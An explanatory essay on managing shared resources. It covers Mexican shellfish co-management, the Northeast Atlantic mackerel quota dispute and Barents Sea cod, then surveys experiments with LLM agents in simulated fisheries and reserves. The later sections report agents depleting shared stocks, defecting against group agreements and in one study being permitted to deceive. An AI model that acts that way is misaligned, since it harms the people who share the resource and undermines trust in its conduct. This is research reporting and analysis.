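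Finally, the group needs a right to exclude outsiders, and it needs officials to enforce that right because divers, though they can shame one another, have no power to arrest strangers. Chile's associations have this legal right, but many of their members consider the government's punishment of poachers ineffective.

Outside money can make up for some of these weaknesses. In La Paz, farther south on the Gulf of California, the government closed an overfished scallop fishery in 2009, and a local nonprofit funded fishers to guard and monitor the stock. Palacios-Abrantes, Herrera-Correal and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the bio-economic performance of a Callo de hacha*, found that the stock grew between 2011 and 2014. It is unclear by how much, because their estimates of the harvestable stock ranged from about 3 to 35 tonnes, depending on how they treated the most crowded plots. Reopening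 the fishery looked profitable in two of their four scenarios.

### Do leaders matter?

In the best-known comparison of co-managed fisheries, Nicolás Gutiérrez, Ray Hilborn and Omar Defeo (2011) examined 130 cases around the world. They scored each fishery on its ecological, social and economic results, then looked for features associated with high scores. Strong leadership came first, followed by individual or community quotas, social cohesion and protected areas. Enforcement mattered less. The most successful fisheries had at least eight favorable features.

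Puerto Peñasco had respected leaders, a close-knit group and protected areas, yet its system collapsed in two months. One case can't refute a pattern across 130, but the pattern is also open to doubt because Gutiérrez and colleagues relied heavily on existing accounts of fisheries, and researchers may prefer to write about places where co-management works. If half of all attempts succeed, and researchers describe every success but only one failure in five, 83% of the described cases will be successes.

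That would exaggerate how often co-management works without necessarily making leadership look important. But a capable leader may also get a project started or attract researchers to it, so the sample may be missing many communities without one. And someone who knows a fishery did well may be quicker to describe its leader as strong.

Gutiérrez later took part in a study that reached a different result, *Five key attributes can increase marine protected areas performance* (2016). Di Franco, Thiriet and colleagues gave 25 Mediterranean protected areas one point each for having more fish than unprotected waters, for higher earnings among fishers there, and for fishers who followed the rules and took part in research and environmental programs. Ten areas got all three points. Strict enforcement was the best predictor of a high score, followed by fishers' involvement in management. Leadership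 among the fishers did not predict success.

The study's scoring favored enforcement because obeying the rules counted toward the score. But strictly enforced areas also did better on fish and on income, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation. Di Franco and colleagues suggest that the staff who run a protected area may do the work that leaders do elsewhere. If so, leaders matter most where no official body organizes the fishers.

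In Kenya, communication between competing fishers seemed to matter for coral reefs. Barnes, Bodin and colleagues (2019), in *Social-ecological alignment and ecological conditions in coral reefs*, asked 648 fishers in five reef communities whom they talked to about fishing and its management. In three communities, fishers who competed for the same species were especially likely to talk to each other. The reefs there had more fish by weight on average than those in the other two, and the fish filled a wider range of ecological roles. Fishers in all five communities tended to have ties with leaders, so those ties don't explain the difference.

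Barnes and colleagues also considered other explanations, including fishing pressure, water temperature and the kinds of social and institutional conditions that Ostrom studied, and still favored communication. Ostrom's laboratory experiments, in which people overused a shared pool less once they could talk, support this view. But with only five communities, the three where competitors talked would have the three best reefs one time in ten by chance, even if talking had no effect. Plentiful fish might also make competitors friendlier, and so more likely to talk.

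Field studies like these rarely isolate the effect of any one of Ostrom's design principles, because communities differ in many ways at once. Puerto Peñasco comes closer than most, since the same community can be compared at different times. From the start, the divers had clear boundaries, a say in the rules, good monitoring and mild penalties, but the government did not recognize their right to the reserves. They managed without that recognition for two years, but not after outsiders arrived.

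Co-management protected shellfish when a small, settled group could see who was taking them and the government helped it to keep outsiders away.

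## Northeast Atlantic mackerel: quotas with no authority above the users

The divers of Puerto Peñasco eventually got help from the Mexican government when outsiders came for their shellfish, but countries that share a fish stock have no government above them to ask. Northeast Atlantic mackerel spawn mainly off western Europe and swim north each summer to feed, passing through the waters of several countries and through international waters. Each country controls fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast. International law requires countries to seek agreement on shared stocks but doesn't specify how to divide them, and a limit on the total catch binds only the countries that accept it. A limit on a resource shared by rival AI companies with no common regulator would likewise bind only the companies that accepted it.

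*North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) lists six coastal parties: Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Greenland, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Russia also catches mackerel, mostly in international waters. All seven set quotas for their own boats.

### How national quotas add up to overfishing

Each autumn, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body that advises governments, recommends a maximum total catch. The figures below, in thousands of tonnes, are from ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). Where the advice was a range, the last column uses the upper end.

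| Year | Advised catch | Sum of national quotas | Actual catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 527–572 | 885 | 877 | 53% |
| 2014 | 927–1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 | 39% |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 9% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |

Since 2010, catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39%. Cheating seems to explain little of this. In 11 of the 15 years to 2024, the fleets together caught less than their combined quotas, and in the other four they exceeded them by at most about 4%. The official catch figures may be unreliable, since ICES suspects considerable underreporting before 2000. Monitoring will improve, at least in UK waters, where boats that fish for mackerel must carry electronic monitoring from 2027 (Strong, 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*). But even if a government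 enforces its own quota perfectly, its boats will still help to overfish the stock if the national quotas add up to too much.

### The quotas for 2026

In September 2025, ICES advised a total catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026. World Fishing's *ICES recommends huge quota cuts to Northeast Atlantic mackerel, blue whiting* reports a cut of nearly 70%, measured against the 576,958 tonnes that ICES had recommended for 2025. WeAreAquaculture's *North East Atlantic mackerel stock at lowest level in 20 years* gives 77%, which is the relevant figure for the fleets because it is measured against the 755,143 tonnes that ICES expected boats to actually catch that year.

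ICES recommended such a large cut because it estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes, below the 3.07 million that it treats as the lower limit for reliable breeding. The advised catch would give the stock a 50% chance of being above that limit in 2027. Even with no fishing, the stock would have a 39% chance of still being below it.

In December 2025, the UK, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed on a cap of 299,010 tonnes, which ICES had calculated as an alternative but had not recommended. The figure comes from a formula that reduces fishing in proportion to how far the stock has shrunk, without the extra caution that ICES applies when the stock is below the limit. ICES estimated that this cap raised the chance of the stock being below the limit in 2027 from 50% to 57%.

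The four also decided how much of the cap to take. In the table, their shares come from the *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) between the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom. The quota that Russia set for itself comes from The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). The first column of figures is calculated from ICES's catch records.

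| Party | Share of catch, 2022–24 | Share of 2026 cap | 2026 quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 21% | 30.55% | 91,348 |
| Norway | 25% | 26.40% | 78,939 |
| Faroe Islands | 13% | 12.00% | 35,881 |
| Iceland | 12% | 10.50% | 31,396 |
| Russia | 10% | 22.5% | 67,548 |
| Total | 81% | 102% | about 305,000 |

These five claims exceed the whole cap even before the EU and Greenland are counted. The EU and Greenland took about 18% of the catch in 2022–24, and if they took the same share of the 2026 cap, the total would be around 120% of the cap. The four parties' own quotas add up to 79.45% of the cap, which is 36% more than the total catch ICES had advised.

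The EU provisionally based its quota on the lower figure from ICES. It also chaired another round of talks on March 5 and 6, 2026, which made no progress, according to the European Commission's *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026). By September, Norway's marine research institute expected a total catch of about 400,000 tonnes for the year (Havforskningsinstituttet's *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026)). This was more than twice the advice, though only about half the 2025 catch.

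### Past catches or present waters?

The EU defends its share by citing continuity. The European Commission says the EU is the only party that has kept its "legitimate share" stable, and that it has pressed the others to follow scientific advice. Past catches are a common basis for dividing quota, partly because boats, factories and jobs already depend on them.

Iceland and the Faroe Islands get more mackerel if quota shares depend on where the fish are now. In 2006 only about 10% of the mackerel catch came from the waters around Iceland, the Faroes and Greenland and from the Norwegian and Barents Seas. By 2014 those waters supplied 49%. Iceland's catch rose from 4,222 tonnes in 2006 to 112,286 in 2008. Iceland had divided the cod quota in its own waters among boats according to their past catches, but dividing mackerel among countries the same way would have left it with almost none.

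A share based on location is hard to calculate because mackerel keep moving. Suppose half the stock spends the four-month summer feeding season in one country's waters and the other half never goes there. The country has one sixth of the stock on average over the year, but half if only the feeding season counts. It could argue for the higher figure because the fish put on much of their weight there, while countries farther south could reply that there would be no fish without the spawning grounds.

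A country that gains from this principle should also lose when the fish leave. The share of the catch taken in northern waters fell from 61% in 2021 to 39% in 2024, although catches also depend on which waters boats may enter. The Faroe Islands, Iceland, Norway and the United Kingdom want scientists to update the report on the stock's distribution every year, partly as a basis for quota shares. Yearly updates would make the shares fit the stock's distribution better, but they would also give the countries a new report to dispute every autumn.

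### Why overfishing helps in negotiations

If countries expect a future agreement to reflect recent catches, each has a reason to catch more before signing it. For example, a country with 10% of a 500,000-tonne cap has a quota of 50,000 tonnes. If it catches 80,000 tonnes one year while the others keep to their 450,000, its share of the catch rises to 15%. If the next agreement copies that share, the country will get about 75,000 tonnes a year from the same cap. A country that holds back catches less now and may also get a smaller share later.

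The mackerel case is consistent with this. Iceland's share of the catch rose from less than 1% in 2006 to an average of 12% in 2022–24, and the Faroe Islands' share rose from 2.5% to 13%. Meanwhile, the share caught by the EU's current members fell from about 37% to 16%. The December agreement gave Iceland 12.5% and the Faroes 13.35%, before quota transfers between the parties and other adjustments. Because the fish had moved north, these figures can't show how much Iceland and the Faroes gained from overfishing itself.

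One remedy would be to base shares only on catches from before the dispute, so that no one could gain by overfishing during it. But that would settle the argument in favor of the countries with a long history of catching mackerel, so the newer ones would have little reason to accept.

An agreement between some of the countries can still help. As with catch shares, a user gains from restraint only if its share times L, the future catch lost for each extra tonne taken now, is greater than 1. Iceland, with 10.5%, gains only if L is above about 9.5. The four parties together hold 79.45%, so as a group they gain if L is above about 1.26. They should therefore be more cautious together than alone. The total catch did fall steeply in 2026, though the alarming scientific advice could also explain that.

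The calculation assumes that outsiders don't catch the fish that the group leaves in the water. The December agreement left 20.55% of the cap for the EU, Greenland and Russia, which had taken about 28% of recent catches. Even if all three had accepted the same cap, they would have had to take a smaller share than usual to keep the total within it.

The four also asked ICES to evaluate long-term rules for setting the cap and the effects of catches always being 10, 20 or 30% above its advice. ICES's *Joint request HCRs Atlantic mackerel* explains that the results would not change its main advice, because some of the countries that manage the stock had not joined the request.

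### What buyers and ports could do

In 2019 mackerel from the region lost its certification as sustainable, which World Fishing attributes to continued overfishing and the poor state of the stock. Catches still rose, from 838,000 tonnes that year to more than 1 million in each of the next four.

Retailers and other buyers formed the North Atlantic Pelagic Advocacy Group to press governments for an agreement. By September 2025 the group had been asking for action for five years, and catches over that time had exceeded the advised level by more than 1 million tonnes (*North East Atlantic mackerel stock reaches its lowest level*). European supermarkets were still calling for a long-term solution in October 2026 (Sturgeon, 2026, *Retailers Warn Europe’s Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing*).

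Catches might have been even higher without this pressure, but there are good reasons to expect it to be weak. Certification depended partly on the condition of the whole stock, so a country could not count on regaining it by cutting its own quota. Scarcity also raises prices, which makes up for some of fishers' lost sales. A supermarket that wants to avoid mackerel only from the countries that overfish has to decide which countries those are, when the countries themselves can't agree on the shares.

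Governments have tried stronger measures against Russia. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, through which countries manage fishing in the region's international waters, limited Russia's mackerel catch there to 1,495 tonnes, or 0.5% of the four-party cap. The Brussels Times reports that other members may not refuel boats carrying more than this or take fish from them at sea. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and Iceland also closed their ports to such boats.

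Russian boats used to catch about 90% of their mackerel in international waters, so the limit would eliminate most of their catch if Russia obeyed it. If it doesn't, the other countries can make fishing more expensive by denying its boats fuel and access to ports. But the measures took effect only on August 28, 2026, well into the summer season. These countries would also find it much harder to use the measures against one another.

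### The advice for 2027

For 2027, ICES advised a catch of up to 352,938 tonnes. Many reports called this a doubling because it was 102% above the previous advice. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) called it an 11% cut, comparing it with the expected catch for 2026. As in the previous year, the advice and the actual catch were so far apart that the reported change depended on which was used as the baseline.

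The estimated spawning stock had risen modestly to 3.2 million tonnes, just above the limit above which ICES gives less cautious advice. Strong quotes Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, as saying that the improvement vindicated the four parties' decision on the 2026 cap.

The evidence for that is weak. Havforskningsinstituttet credits the sharp fall in catches, but also a reasonable number of two-year-old fish joining the spawning stock, which nobody could have counted on. Because the countries couldn't agree, the actual catch was about 100,000 tonnes above the four-party cap. In 2025, ICES forecast a 65% chance that the stock would be below the limit in 2027 with a catch of 435,000 tonnes, the closest scenario it had calculated. The countries took a large risk, and the first result was good. Even if everyone follows the new advice, there is a 33% chance that the stock will be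 below the limit in 2028.

The coastal states had planned to negotiate the 2027 cap in October 2026. At the start of that month, Gatt was still calling for an agreement among all of them. The four-party shares apply through 2028 unless the four decide otherwise, so a new cap alone would not settle the dispute with the EU.

### Barents Sea cod

Norway and Russia have shared a cod stock in the Barents Sea for decades without a similar dispute. *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that a joint commission has set the quotas since 1976. Since 1993 it has also handled inspections and the exchange of catch data. Other countries, including Iceland and the EU's members, receive 14% of the cod quota, and Norway and Russia split the rest roughly equally.

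Because the split is fixed, neither country can gain a larger share by overfishing before the next meeting. Each also has a large stake in the stock. For a country with 43% of the quota, restraint is the better choice when L is above about 2.3. Many of the young cod grow up in Russian waters while the adults spawn off Norway, so each country could badly damage the other's fishery.

This arrangement did not keep cod plentiful. The quota fell from 1 million tonnes in 2013 to about 285,000 in 2026, the lowest since 1991. In October 2026 the commission raised it by 14%, to 325,000 tonnes for 2027, the first increase in six years. To help the cod recover, it kept the fishery closed for capelin, a small fish that cod eat. Sedova (2026) reports in *Россия и Норвегия определились с общим объемом квот на 2027 год* that the two countries also extended their rules for managing cod and haddock and approved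 a joint research program.

They did this despite the war in Ukraine. Norway has closed all but three of its ports to Russian fishing boats since 2022, and it barred two large Russian companies from its waters after the EU imposed sanctions on them in 2025. Russia protested but kept negotiating. If its boats lost access to Norwegian waters altogether, they might catch more young cod in their own, which would hurt both countries.

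Fixed shares let Norway and Russia cut their cod catches together when the stock declined, whereas the mackerel countries had to argue about who should make the cuts. The shares may not be the only reason the cod arrangement worked better, since two countries can agree more easily than seven and the cod did not move into a new claimant's waters.

National quotas could keep the total catch within a common limit only when all the countries fishing the stock accepted shares that added up to no more than 100%.

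## LLM agents in simulated commons without rules

The mackerel countries at least set quotas for their own boats, but researchers have also tested how LLM agents use a shared stock when no rule limits their catch. The best-known tests use GovSim, the simulation by Piatti and colleagues in which a full lake can sustain a monthly catch of 10 tons for each of five users.

### A year on the lake

All five agents in a run are copies of the same language model. They receive identical instructions, which explain how the fish regrow and avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation. Each month has four steps:

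1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The simulation carries out all five decisions at once and announces what each agent caught.
3. The agents discuss whatever they like.
4. The remaining fish double.

A run lasts twelve months unless the stock falls below 5 tons, which ends the fishing for good. Promises made in the discussions don't bind anyone. The first harvest comes before the first discussion, so the agents choose their first catch without any agreement.

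In 2024 Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and on two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. They ran each model five times per scenario. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going all year in 8 of its 15 runs, or 53%. Most of the models failed in every run. All of them are now outdated, so the scores matter less than what raised or lowered them.

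The agents managed the lake better when they could talk to each other. Among the four best models, overuse rose by 22% when the agents could not communicate. When a model had to choose a catch in isolation, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit that the lake could support, much as the people in Ostrom's laboratory experiments kept unenforced promises. But the agreements were fragile. When an agent instructed to maximize its own profit joined after three months, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

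Piatti and colleagues also tried a remedy based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. However, that amount was the largest sustainable catch, which the agents otherwise had to work out themselves. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from being given the number rather than from moral reasoning.

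### The 2025 replication

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir et al., 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, kept the fishery going for all twelve months in every run. GPT-4o did so partly by underfishing, with each agent catching about 71 tons over the year when 120 were available.

The universalization sentence made a large difference for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Without it, each of the five agents took exactly 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake. With it, each agent caught 120 tons over the year, the most that the lake can sustain. The agents shared the fish equally both times, so equal sharing is poor evidence of restraint.

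Curvo and colleagues also mixed models. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents began by overfishing, then cut its catch after the others objected, and the lake survived. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake survived in one of three runs. With three such agents, it collapsed in the first month, because the first harvest left too few fish for persuasion to help.

### Hundreds of agents that copy success

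GovSim queries a model repeatedly for every agent, so large groups take a lot of computation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) queries the model only to create strategies. The model describes each strategy in words, then turns it into a program that plays the game without further queries. This allows groups of 256 agents, and a developer can read the program before using it. The researchers requested half the strategies with words such as "altruistic" and half with words such as "selfish".

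In their common-pool game, n players share a stock S for 20 rounds. Each round, a player takes either a restrained share, S/(2n), or twice as much. If R is what remains and K is the most the pool can hold, the next stock is

R + 2R(1 − R/K), up to a maximum of K

If everyone holds back when the pool is full, half of it remains and the pool refills completely, but nothing remains if everyone takes the double share. The players can't communicate, and they see how many of them held back in the last round but not who.

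Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and one of the two attitudes. After playing, each user compared earnings with a randomly chosen user and sometimes copied that user's choices. Copying was more likely when the other user had earned more, but the probability never exceeded 73%. The simulation repeated this 2,000 times, with occasional random changes. The table shows where the population settled. An efficiency of 0% is the lowest total harvest the game allows, and 100% the highest.

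| Group size | Users with a collective attitude | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 91% |
| 64 | 19% | 15% |

One reason for the difference is that a player in a large group, like the holder of a small catch share, bears little of the damage from its own overharvesting. Suppose the pool is full and one player takes a double share once, while everyone else holds back throughout. By the game's formula, that player later loses about 35% of the gain to the smaller stock in a group of 4, but less than 2% in a group of 64. The player comes out ahead in both cases if nobody reacts, so this can't be the whole explanation.

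Small groups also differ more from one another. If half of all users choose restrained strategies, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of restrained users. These users will earn a lot, and others will copy them. A group of 64 will almost never consist entirely of restrained users. Nearly every group that size has a similar mix, and within each group the greedy users earn more than the restrained ones.

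One model's behavior also contributed. In groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose programs kept a small pool healthy even when they came from "selfish" prompts. In groups of 64, its programs were only about 50% efficient even when all of them came from "collective" prompts. The collective programs from the other two models did well together in groups of every size. A large group can therefore preserve the pool, but users tend to abandon the strategies that do so as they imitate one another. Real users might switch models less readily than the simulated ones, since Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty and the cost of switching.

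### A reserve that regrows like fish

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues simulated a shared electricity reserve instead of a fishery. Four copies of a model each manage electricity for one user, who has a surplus by day and a shortage at night. After using their own surplus, the four users together still need 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night. The agents can draw this from the reserve, which follows the logistic formula and regrows fastest when half full. They can also reduce some of their users' demand or add some of the surplus to the reserve. If the reserve runs out, they have to buy power from the grid.

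The instructions tell each agent to maintain its own user's supply. They also warn that heavy use of the reserve can reduce its future capacity for everyone, but they don't tell the agents to conserve it. The agents can't communicate, and they don't know how much the others have taken or that the run will end after 24 rounds.

The researchers kept demand the same and varied how fast the reserve regrew. The last column of the table below shows how far the reserve was under its most productive level on average, with the range across three models.

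| Peak regrowth per round (kWh) | Combined need (kWh) | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 11 | none |
| 11 | 11 | 0–0.5% |
| 10 | 11 | 13–36% |
| 9.17 | 11 | 39–58% |

In the first two conditions the agents could preserve the reserve without giving anything up, so their success there is little evidence of restraint. In the last condition they had to give up a little, and they practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. While the reserve was still at its most productive level, a cut of about half a kWh per user, roughly 5% of a user's demand at night, would have closed the gap. Instead the agents protected their supply early on, and over 90% of the purchases from the grid came in the second half of the run.

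The agents in the energy experiment could see the reserve falling, but that wasn't enough to protect it. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) found that agents depleted a shared resource less when they knew how much was left, though in a different game in which agents also attack one another.

### Was the depletion avoidable?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks. Both count each kWh bought from the grid as a loss of 1 and each kWh of reduced demand as a loss of ½, and both give later losses less weight.

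In the social-planner benchmark, a planner chooses one policy for all four users to minimize their combined losses. In the open-access benchmark, each user chooses its own best policy given what the others do, and ignores the harm it causes them. Unlike in Gordon's model of open access, the number of users is fixed, and each will still depend on the same reserve in the future.

When each round counts 5% less than the one before, both benchmarks preserve the reserve in all four conditions. The depletion was therefore avoidable, and selfishness alone doesn't explain it. When each round counts 10% less, the planner still preserves the reserve, but the open-access users run it down in the two scarce conditions. Their average shortfalls are 36% and 58%, close to those of the worst LLM agents. The difference between the two discount rates compounds, so a loss ten rounds away keeps about 60% of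 its weight at 5% but only 35% at 10%.

The LLM agents thus behaved like impatient users, but they may instead have misunderstood the regrowth or expected the others to drain the reserve anyway. Greater reasoning effort reduced Gemini's shortfall from 46% to 10%, which suggests that poor planning caused much of it. Greater reasoning effort did not help the GPT or Grok agents. The benchmarks are also simplified, since they cover only fixed-fraction policies, such as always requesting 80% of what a user needs.

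### Few tests of the strongest models

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. Willis and colleagues tested a similar set, with Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Grok, and kept reasoning effort low to save money. Most of these models are small and cheap.

Other recent GovSim studies didn't test the strongest models of late 2026 either. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and models of similar age. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) included Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with smaller models such as GPT-5.4 Mini.

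Stronger models would probably do the arithmetic better. In the original GovSim study, a model's skill at choosing a sustainable catch on its own accounted for 92% of the variation in how long its groups lasted. But a model can calculate the sustainable catch and still take more.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which compared 25 models in economic games, provides the nearest evidence on willingness to cooperate. Four leading Anthropic models had cooperation rates of 69–71.5%, while two of OpenAI's newest small models had rates of 1.5–6.3%. A model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than its size or reasoning ability did. The games had no regrowing stock, but the results give some reason to doubt that more capable models will automatically show more restraint.

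### Restraint or a familiar story?

The training data of language models includes a great deal of writing about overfishing. For newer models, it may even include GovSim's prompts, which have been public since 2024. An agent that takes 10 tons may therefore be repeating what characters in stories about overfishing are supposed to do.

One way to check is to change the story but keep the arithmetic. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without discussions on a Qwen3.5 model, playing each story 50 times. The fishery lasted an average of 5.6 months, the pasture 2.6 and the polluted river 1.4. Familiarity with overfishing could explain these differences, but so could the complexity of the stories. Piatti and colleagues point out that the fishery involves only fish, while an agent on the pasture has to track both sheep and grass.

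Curvo and colleagues found that agents did better when, instead of fishing, they shared a house and had to remove trash before the house became unlivable. The researchers describe the two tasks as mathematically equivalent, yet nearly all the models lasted twelve months in the house, including several that had emptied the lake almost immediately. Some groups discussed taking turns, as housemates do with chores. Wording mattered less in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), where two models behaved much the same when a game about contributing money became a story about a community project, although its researchers ran that version only once. Still, a fishery score is a poor guide to how the same agents would treat another resource.

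A stricter test is whether agents stop making sacrifices that are useless. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six agents 40 units each and asked them to fill a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, a disaster might destroy whatever they had kept. The researchers varied the probability of disaster from 0 to 100%.

An equal share of the target is 20 units. At a 10% risk, an agent that contributes nothing keeps 36 units on average, compared with 20 if it contributes its share. Yet four of the five models contributed about 20 at every risk above zero. When the risk was zero and contributions protected nobody, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing. For the other four, contributing seems to have been a default that had little to do with the risk.

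A fishery test could apply the same idea by changing how fast the fish grow. If the stock grew by 50% a month instead of doubling, a full lake could sustain a monthly catch of less than 7 tons per agent. Agents that still took 10 would be following a habit, and the stock would shrink.

Such habits can also fail when a group mixes different models. In Huynh and colleagues' game, six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When a Qwen3 agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, mostly because the Qwen3 agent skipped its last payment. Tests that use only copies of one model can't reveal this weakness.

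Instructions can remove the habit of contributing in some situations. Huynh and colleagues added a line to the start of a neutrally worded prompt telling each agent that only its own final cash payoff mattered. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution fell from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini's fell from 20 to 1.4. Both still contributed about 20 units when the risk was 10%. A principal who wants an agent to put the principal's interests first may give it a similar instruction, so generosity under a neutral prompt is weak evidence of how the agent will behave when deployed.

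## Experiments that give LLM agents rules, leaders and sanctions

If one line in a prompt can stop an agent from being generous, a group that shares a resource may need rules that also work on selfish agents. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments in which small groups of LLM agents can make laws, elect leaders, sign contracts or punish one another.

### Laws that agents write themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents run a GovSim fishery for up to 12 rounds and can pass laws for it. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and when these run out it starves and leaves the game.

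After each harvest the agents discuss the fishery and propose laws, which they write as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between the agents and a shared treasury, or expel a member. The simulation tests each proposal on a copy of the game, returns faulty ones for repair, and shows the agents a summary with a preview of the effects before they vote. If a majority approves, the program runs every round from then on. Agents in the original GovSim could only make promises.

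The study compared groups with and without this power on three lakes. The last two columns show the share of 40 runs (five for each of eight models) that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | What five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely sufficient | falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
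| Too poor | falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

On the rich lake, 30 runs succeeded with laws and 21 without. If laws made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 3.5% of the time. But the study made six comparisons of this kind, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%. A benefit on the rich lake is plausible but unproven. Laws had almost no benefit on the two poorer lakes.

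### Voting to expel a member

On the poorest lake, the sustainable catch eventually falls to 28 units, which is exactly what four agents need. Expelling one member early would have let the others survive, as long as they didn't overfish. The study counts such a run as a success because nobody starves.

The agents often proposed expulsions but almost never passed them. Across the three lakes, 17% of proposals would have expelled someone named in the preview. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. Many of the expulsion proposals were also more drastic than necessary. On the poorest lake, 91 of 118 would have removed at least two members.

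To find out what put voters off, the study took one law from an earlier run and had the eight models vote on different versions of it. When the preview showed a named agent leaving immediately, 8% voted yes. When the expulsion would happen only in a later round, so that the preview showed no effects, 55% voted yes. Two thirds of these voters mentioned the expulsion in their explanations, so most had noticed it. Adding a line that named the future victim reduced approval to 33%. Most of that drop came from ballots where the voter was the victim. Naming another agent lowered approval by only about 6 percentage points.

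The prompt mattered even more. On the poorest lake, 34% of agents voted for a law that would expel them. That share rose to 91% when the prompt included a sentence about their duty to the community, and fell to 2.5% when it included one telling them to follow their own interest. An operator who writes the prompts can therefore largely decide how such a vote turns out.

When the treasury on the poorest lake started with 100 units, 11 of the 40 runs succeeded instead of one. All five members stayed in ten of those 11, so expulsion was mostly unnecessary for success. The agents still had to pass laws to hand out the money. At the lake's lowest level, the sustainable catch is 7 units less than the group needs each round, so 100 units would cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. Even so, the other 29 runs failed, and the study's measure of overfishing hardly changed.

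When the models reasoned at length before proposing and voting, there were also 11 successes, all in groups that had expelled members. When one agent could enact laws without a vote, there were only six, too few to rule out chance. The single rulers passed fewer laws than the voting groups, so it's hard to tell whether one-agent rule was a bad idea or these rulers did too little.

### Elected and appointed leaders

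A leader can coordinate a group without binding laws. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Each round, four candidates propose plans for the fishery and the other agents vote. All the agents see the winner's plan before the harvest, but each chooses its own catch in private. Afterward, only the leader sees what everyone caught, and it reports on this to the group. The candidates have assigned personalities, ranging from altruistic agents, which put the group first even when that leaves them worse off, to competitive ones, which try to do better than everyone else.

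Across 640 runs with three models, groups with elected leaders caught on average 55% more fish than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long. They also caught 17% more than groups with a fixed leader, though that comparison averages over good and bad fixed leaders. The table shows the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

| Leadership | Total catch | Rounds survived (of 6) |
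|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |

A prosocial leader, which tries to do well for the group without neglecting itself, did better than the average elected one. The same was true when GPT-4o agents had permission to deceive and in groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents. But elections usually kept bad leaders out, since competitive candidates often received no votes. Someone who can choose a prosocial leader in advance may not need an election, but when the agents in a group have different principals, their dispositions may be unknown.

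The comparison with leaderless groups has another weakness. In an elected group of eight, the four candidates have assigned personalities and all of them fish, while no agent in a leaderless group has an assigned personality. On a full lake, each of eight agents can safely take 6.25 units on average, and the altruistic candidates took only about 3 to 5. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from including a few agents with very modest catches, regardless of who won the election.

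### Bosses and kings

The leaders in Faulkner and colleagues' experiment could only persuade, but Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent more power than the others. The setup is adapted from a laboratory experiment that Ostrom helped design. Four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120, and the pool is lost if less than $12 remains. The agents can't talk to each other.

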